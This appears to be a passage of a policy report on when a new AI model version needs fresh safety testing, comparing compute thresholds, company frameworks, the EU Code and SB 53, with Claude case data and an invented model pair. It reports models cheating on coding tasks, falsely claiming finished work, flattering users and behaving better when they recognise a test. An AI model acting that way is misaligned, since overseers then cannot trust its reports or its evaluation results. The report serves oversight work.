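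The "negligible margin of error" is necessary because benchmark scores are noisy. If two equally capable models take ten independent benchmarks, the chance that the new one scores no higher on any of them is only about one in a thousand. But the margin is large on a small benchmark. With a reference score of 40% on 100 questions, chance alone could produce a difference of about 14 points, enough to hide a 2.1x increase in effective compute. With 1,000 questions, the margin falls to about 4 points, or 1.3x. A developer shouldn't be able to pass by choosing a benchmark too small to detect a difference. These figures assume that the two models' errors are independent, and giving both models the same questions would usually reduce the noise.

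The last condition is mainly the one that covers propensities, and it depends on what the developer already knows, so a developer that has never tested for deception won't know of any difference in deception between the models. The condition would work much better if the developer also had to rerun A's propensity tests on B, with questions that resemble any new training data.

A developer whose model passes the test has fewer duties. According to METR, it can do lighter evaluations, less external testing, less monitoring after release and simpler reporting for the risks where the models are similar. Under the monitoring rules described by Samwald and colleagues, a developer must normally give independent evaluators free access to its most capable released version, including the written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. Similarly safe models are exempt from this requirement.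 According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the developer also needn't publish summaries of its safety framework and model report.

The developer still has to justify the comparison to the AI Office and explain how both models meet their conditions. But the exemption removes some of the people most likely to discover that the comparison was wrong. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to fully assess every model that relied on the old one. That is a long time to leave a model on the market when the evidence for its safety no longer holds.

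Another part of the Code (Samwald and colleagues) could help more with comparing successive models. It requires developers to describe how they intend to develop a model further over the next six months, and how future versions may differ in capabilities and propensities. Developers must also list foreseeable conditions under which their safety justification would no longer hold. If a developer does this carefully for A, the AI Office can later compare B with a forecast written before B existed.

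### How the law counts later training

Under the European Commission's guidelines, later training counts toward a model's compute total. An outside company that modifies a model heavily enough can become its provider, but its transparency duties cover only the modification, according to the copy of the *Code of Practice* published by Zacherl (2025), one of the Code's vice-chairs. A developer updating its own model must revise the documentation and keep the old version for ten years, which at least leaves a record for later comparison.

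California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A model pretrained with 0.9 × 10^26 operations therefore becomes a frontier model if the developer adds 0.2 × 10^26 operations of reinforcement learning, even though this increases its training compute by only 22%.

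California's threshold may miss some strong models. Faisal reported a figure of less than 10^26 FLOP for most of the 2026 Claude models. If that figure includes post-training, those models would be below the threshold despite being among the most capable available.

Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers must explain how they decide that a modification is substantial. The law doesn't set the criterion, so a company could use effective compute, test scores or a list of training changes, as long as it publishes its approach. Large developers must also define thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which may have several levels, as METR (2025) notes in a revised template.

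### The criteria compared

| Criterion | What it measures | Known before training ends? | Can outsiders check it? | Covers propensity? | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective-compute limit | Training compute and gains from better methods | Partly; the gain is an estimate | Rarely, because they can't run both recipes | No | Put improvements into stages that the measure leaves out |
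| OpenAI, 2025 | Plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold | Only as a forecast | Partly, from published test results | Mostly once capability is already high | Treat a large change as an incremental update |
| Google, version 3.1 | Capability gained since the last full assessment | No; Google checks after post-training | Very little | Mostly above the stealth level | Rely on general benchmarks that miss the gain |
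| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Capability of public models, risk from internal ones | No | Partly, from risk reports and some outside reviews | For internal models, and in the analysis itself | Set a high bar for "significantly" |
| EU similarity test | Benchmark scores and known differences, for each risk | Only design differences | The AI Office can, from the developer's report | Only differences the developer knows of | Use small tests, or avoid looking for differences |
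| SB 53 | Total operations, and the developer's own definition of a substantial change | Yes for planned operations | Partly, from the published framework | Only if the developer includes it | Define "substantial" narrowly |

Only the two criteria based on compute give a developer much information before a long training run finishes. The developer can use the planned compute figure to book testers and schedule pauses. The capability criteria are more accurate, but most of the evidence they need arrives when the model is nearly ready and any delay is expensive. A developer can use compute to plan the tests, then use capability results to decide whether the old findings still apply.

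These criteria can give different results for the same model. In an example from an earlier section, 5% more reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding doubled a model's mathematics score. A limit on total training compute would not detect this change, but Google's check after post-training probably would. If the coding score had also risen, the model would fail the EU comparison for cyberattacks but might still pass it for biological weapons.

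Neither a compute limit nor the three companies' current rules would clearly have required new tests for the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Under the EU test, the result would depend on whether someone recognized the new reward signal as a foreseeable source of a listed risk, and ordinary flattery may not be on the list. SB 53 might have required a new report, but only if OpenAI's definition of a substantial modification included a change to the reward signal.

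## A worked decision for a new model version

In August 2025, Anthropic used its 4x effective-compute rule to decide that Claude Opus 4.1 didn't need a full round of tests. It ran a smaller set anyway and published the results, so anyone can see what Anthropic would have missed by relying on the rule alone.

### Claude Opus 4.1

Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) compares Claude Opus 4.1 with Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had fully tested and released in May. Anthropic found that Opus 4.1 was not "notably more capable" because it met neither the 4x condition nor the six-month one. Outsiders can confirm the six-month finding, since only about three months had passed, but they can't confirm the 4x finding because Anthropic gave no value for K.

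Anthropic ran only automated tests. It left out trials with human participants, expert attempts to get dangerous help from the model, new tests by governments, and one of its two sets of AI research tasks.

| Test | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard software problems solved, out of 42 | 16.6 | 18.4 |
| Hacking challenges solved, out of 35 | 16 | 18 |
| First long virology task, score | 0.84 | 0.86 |
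| Second long virology task, score | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Safe responses to harmful requests | 97.3% | 98.8% |
| Cheating on hard coding tasks | 9% | 12% |
| Cheating on impossible tasks when told not to | 19% | 18% |
| Cheating in one training environment | 15% | 10% |

The capability results fit a small K. If each doubling of compute adds 0.5 to the log-odds of success, as in earlier examples, the software result gives a K of about 1.3 and the hacking result about 1.4. But the hacking test had only 35 challenges, so the 95% range for its estimate runs from 0.4 to 5, and the test alone could not have ruled out a 4x increase.

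Behavior was also mostly similar, as Anthropic had expected from how it built the model. The clearest difference was that Opus 4.1 cooperated with egregious misuse about 25% less often. Anthropic also measured cheating in six ways, three of which are in the table. The average rate was 18.2% for both models, but individual rates differed by up to five percentage points. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.1 might be somewhat more likely to cheat in real use.

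Two of the comparisons depended on details of the testing. Anthropic first reported that Opus 4 cheated on 5% of the impossible tasks when told not to, then found an error and corrected the figure to 19%. Compared with the old figure, Opus 4.1's 18% would have looked like more than a threefold increase. Anthropic later explained that the lower score on the second virology task came from a difference in setup, since it had not used a version of Opus 4.1 without safety training.

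In *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement*, the blogger thezvi accepts that small updates shouldn't need full tests but finds Anthropic's criteria "a little loose" in practice. The coding company Windsurf reported a gain about as large as the one from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4, so the benchmarks may have understated the practical improvement. Anthropic changed its chat app's system prompt at about the same time, which makes some users' impressions hard to interpret.

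### Larger changes below the same limit

Anthropic's limit had already allowed a bigger jump in 2024. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* reports that the model had less than 4x the effective compute of Claude 3 Opus but solved 64% of the problems on an internal coding test, up from 38%. Its score on a set of graduate-level science questions rose from 50.4% to 59.4%. With the same assumed slope, K is 4.4 for coding and 1.7 for science, with a geometric mean of 2.7. The example shows how a model can stay below an overall limit while improving a great deal at one kind of work. It doesn't show that Anthropic misapplied its rule, because Anthropic may have measured effective compute quite differently. Anthropic also tested this model even though it was below the limit, with help from the UK's AI Safety Institute.

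Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a better test of whether behavior stays the same. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 *System Card* (2025) reports that the model was also below the "notably more capable" threshold. Yet its score for misaligned behavior was less than half that of Claude Sonnet 4, which is an improvement. Anthropic had introduced new safety training for Sonnet 4.5, so the premise that both models were trained the same way was false.

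Part of the improvement may have come from the model noticing that it was being tested. In about 13% of the simulated conversations, Sonnet 4.5 refused or objected on the grounds that the situation looked like a test or a trick, and it generally behaved unusually well afterward. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signals of this awareness, misalignment was still lower than in earlier models, which suggests that much of the improvement was real.

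Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.5 a comprehensive assessment, and the results give reason for caution about relying on automated tests. Anthropic found that the model did as well as Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, or slightly better, on a range of biology tasks. But in a trial with human participants, it was meaningfully more helpful than earlier models and led to substantially higher scores. Anthropic had skipped such trials for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5.

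For more recent releases, the comparison is in words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Sonnet 5 did not advance the company's capability frontier. It also judged that the model's alignment risk was very low, but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models.

### An invented pair of models

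The models A and B in the rest of this section are invented, along with all of their results. The developer fully tested A in March and finished B in July. Both models share a base model that took 10^25 FLOP to pretrain. Reinforcement learning used 10% as much compute as pretraining for A and 30% for B, and most of the increase went to coding. B's total training compute is therefore

1.3 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 1.18

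times A's.

The developer tests both models on the same 400 coding tasks and 400 biology questions, all written after training ended, and gives them the same tools and token budget. It has also trained smaller models with A's recipe and found that each doubling of compute adds about 0.5 to the log-odds of success in both subjects.

| Subject | A's score | B's score | K | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
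| Coding | 40% | 68% | 5.0 | 3.3 to 7.5 |
| Biology | 50% | 57% | 1.5 | 1.0 to 2.2 |
| Equally weighted average | | | 2.7 | 2.1 to 3.6 |

The average is the geometric mean of the two, √(5 × 1.5), or about 2.7. An overall K of 2.7 would predict scores of 58% in coding, which is 10 points too low, and 67% in biology, which is 10 points too high. The average's whole range is below 4, so a developer who looked only at the last row could wrongly feel confident that B didn't need new tests.

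With biology at 1.5x, coding could reach 10.7x before the average reached 4x. Adding more subjects makes this worse. If the developer averaged five subjects and four had not improved at all, the fifth could reach 1,024x (4^5) before the average reached the limit. Giving coding more weight helps only if it counts for more than about 81% of the average, which is when B's average passes 4x.

The ranges in the table cover only chance variation in the scores. If the true slope were 0.6, K for coding would be 3.8, and if it were 0.4, K would be 7.5. K for biology would stay below 2 in both cases.

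The developer also plans to release B with a new scaffold, which lets the model work for longer and hand parts of a job to copies of itself. The scaffold improves A's results on agentic tasks as much as 5x more training compute would. The total gain on agentic coding could be as low as 5x if the scaffold and the new training fix the same weaknesses, and it is 25x if the gains multiply. For agentic biology tasks, the same reasoning gives 5x to 7.5x.

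Finally, the developer measures three tendencies with 5,000 runs of each model, using the old scaffold. It has decided to tolerate a change of one percentage point.

| Behavior | A | B | 95% range for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering the user | 3.0% | 3.1% | −0.6 to +0.8 |
| Falsely claiming to have finished a task | 1.5% | 1.4% | −0.6 to +0.4 |
| Cheating on coding tasks | 2.0% | 5.0% | +2.3 to +3.7 |

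The first two count as unchanged because each range lies entirely within one point of zero. With only 1,000 runs of each model, the range for flattery would have been about −1.4 to +1.6, so the developer could not have concluded that flattery was unchanged.

### The decision under each rule

| Rule, with a 4x limit | Result for B | What the developer has to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Raw training compute | 1.18x | Nothing |
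| Average effective compute | 2.7x | Nothing |
| Effective compute by domain | 5x in coding, 1.5x in biology | Dangers related to coding, such as hacking and automated AI research |
| Full system with its scaffold | 5x to 25x in coding, 5x to 7.5x in biology | Every danger that involves the model working as an agent, including in biology |

A six-month calendar clause would not require tests either, since only four months have passed. The developer should follow the last rule because it describes what users will get.

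The domain rule alone would have left some doubt, because the range for coding includes 4x. About 900 more coding tasks would raise the lower end to 4x if the scores stayed the same, but they aren't worth running because the scaffold puts B over the limit anyway.

None of the four rules detects the rise in cheating. To catch it, the developer needs its separate list of training changes, which should have included the tripling of reinforcement learning. The new coding rewards are the likely cause, and the developer can check this by testing saved versions from different points in the run.

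### Which of A's findings still hold

| Decision | Findings |
|---|---|
| Carry over | Tests of the shared base model, and checks of its pretraining text |
| Check briefly | Biology help without the new scaffold, flattery, false claims of finished work, and refusals of harmful requests |
| Establish anew | Hacking, AI research, biology done by an agent, cheating, deception, sabotage, and how well monitoring catches them |

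The new version's base model has exactly the same weights, so findings about the base model carry over. Few such findings exist, since most safety tests use the finished model.

How much biology testing B needs depends on how far A was below the danger level. B could be up to 2.2x ahead of A, so if A was only 2x below that level, the developer should run the full biology tests. Even if the margin was wider, the check should include a small trial with people, given what happened with Opus 4.5.

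Flattery and false claims need only a short check because their rates did not change. They still need that check because the earlier runs used the old scaffold, and longer jobs give B more chances to make false claims. If flattery had doubled to 6% with the new scaffold, 500 runs would probably reveal it.

Cheating needs a full investigation, including tests for deception and sabotage outside coding. The developer knows that B cheats more often on this set of tasks, but not whether B would also hide the cheating or cheat when the stakes are higher.

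### A record that a reviewer could audit

The developer should write most of the record before seeing B's results, so that it can't choose the baseline or the weights to suit the answer it wants.

| Entry | What to record for B |
|---|---|
| Baseline | The exact saved version of A, the date of its last full tests, and every release since |
| Datasets | The version of each test set, checks for leaked questions, A's scores when rerun, and the reason for any weights |
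| Estimate and uncertainty | K for each domain with its range, the slope, and the models used to measure the slope |
| Training changes | The rise in reinforcement learning from 10% to 30%, and every new reward, dataset, grader and training prompt |
| Tested configuration | The saved version, system prompt, tools, scaffold, token budget and number of attempts, and whether the model had safety training |
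| Retest conditions | The results, incidents or product changes that would end reliance on A's findings |

Models change during training, so it matters which saved version the developer tests. For Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, Anthropic found that different saved versions were strongest in different domains, so it counted the best score from any of them, which is a cautious way to judge capability. For propensities, the developer should test the version it will release, because users won't encounter the others.

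The baseline may also differ between findings. After the new tests, B becomes the baseline for hacking, but A remains the baseline for biology without the scaffold. If the next model, C, is 3x ahead of B in biology, it is 4.5x ahead of A and needs full tests. Anthropic warns of a "frog-boiling effect" on one set of its biology questions, where gradual gains could hide that a model has crossed an important threshold. Keeping A as the baseline until someone repeats the full biology tests prevents this.

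Retest conditions should be specific enough that a reviewer can tell whether one has occurred. For B, the developer might commit to new tests if:

- any domain reaches 4x compared with the last model fully tested in that domain
- the setup or the training changes in any of the ways listed in the sections on scaffolding and small training changes
- monitoring finds cheating in more than 6% of a random sample of real coding jobs

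Anthropic's published record for Opus 4.1 was incomplete by this standard. It included the name of the baseline and detailed test results, but not an estimate of K or a description of the training changes. Anthropic may have kept both in an internal record that a reviewer with access could check.

### Signs that the comparison has failed

Some problems appear only after the developer has made its decision. Any of these is a good reason to stop relying on A's results until someone has explained it:

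- **The range for K includes the limit.** The developer should treat the model as over the limit or collect more data.
- **B's score on a held-out test is outside the predicted range.** The curve behind K may be wrong, or B may have improved in a way that the other tests missed.
- **A's scores change when testers run the old tests again.** The original figure may have been wrong, as it was for Opus 4, or the setup may have changed.
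- **B recognizes tests more often than A did.** A lower rate of bad behavior may then reflect better detection of tests.
- **People get much more out of B than the automated tests suggested.** Reports from users are noisy, but a large gap is worth a proper trial.
- **Propensities move in opposite directions.** Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that the model was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models but less likely to claim falsely that it had finished a task. A single honesty score could have hidden both changes.
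- **An incident reveals something that earlier tests missed.** With the same release, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The reason was greater uncertainty after recent incidents in its cybersecurity tests. A developer relying on older findings would have had to reconsider them even if K had been exactly 1.
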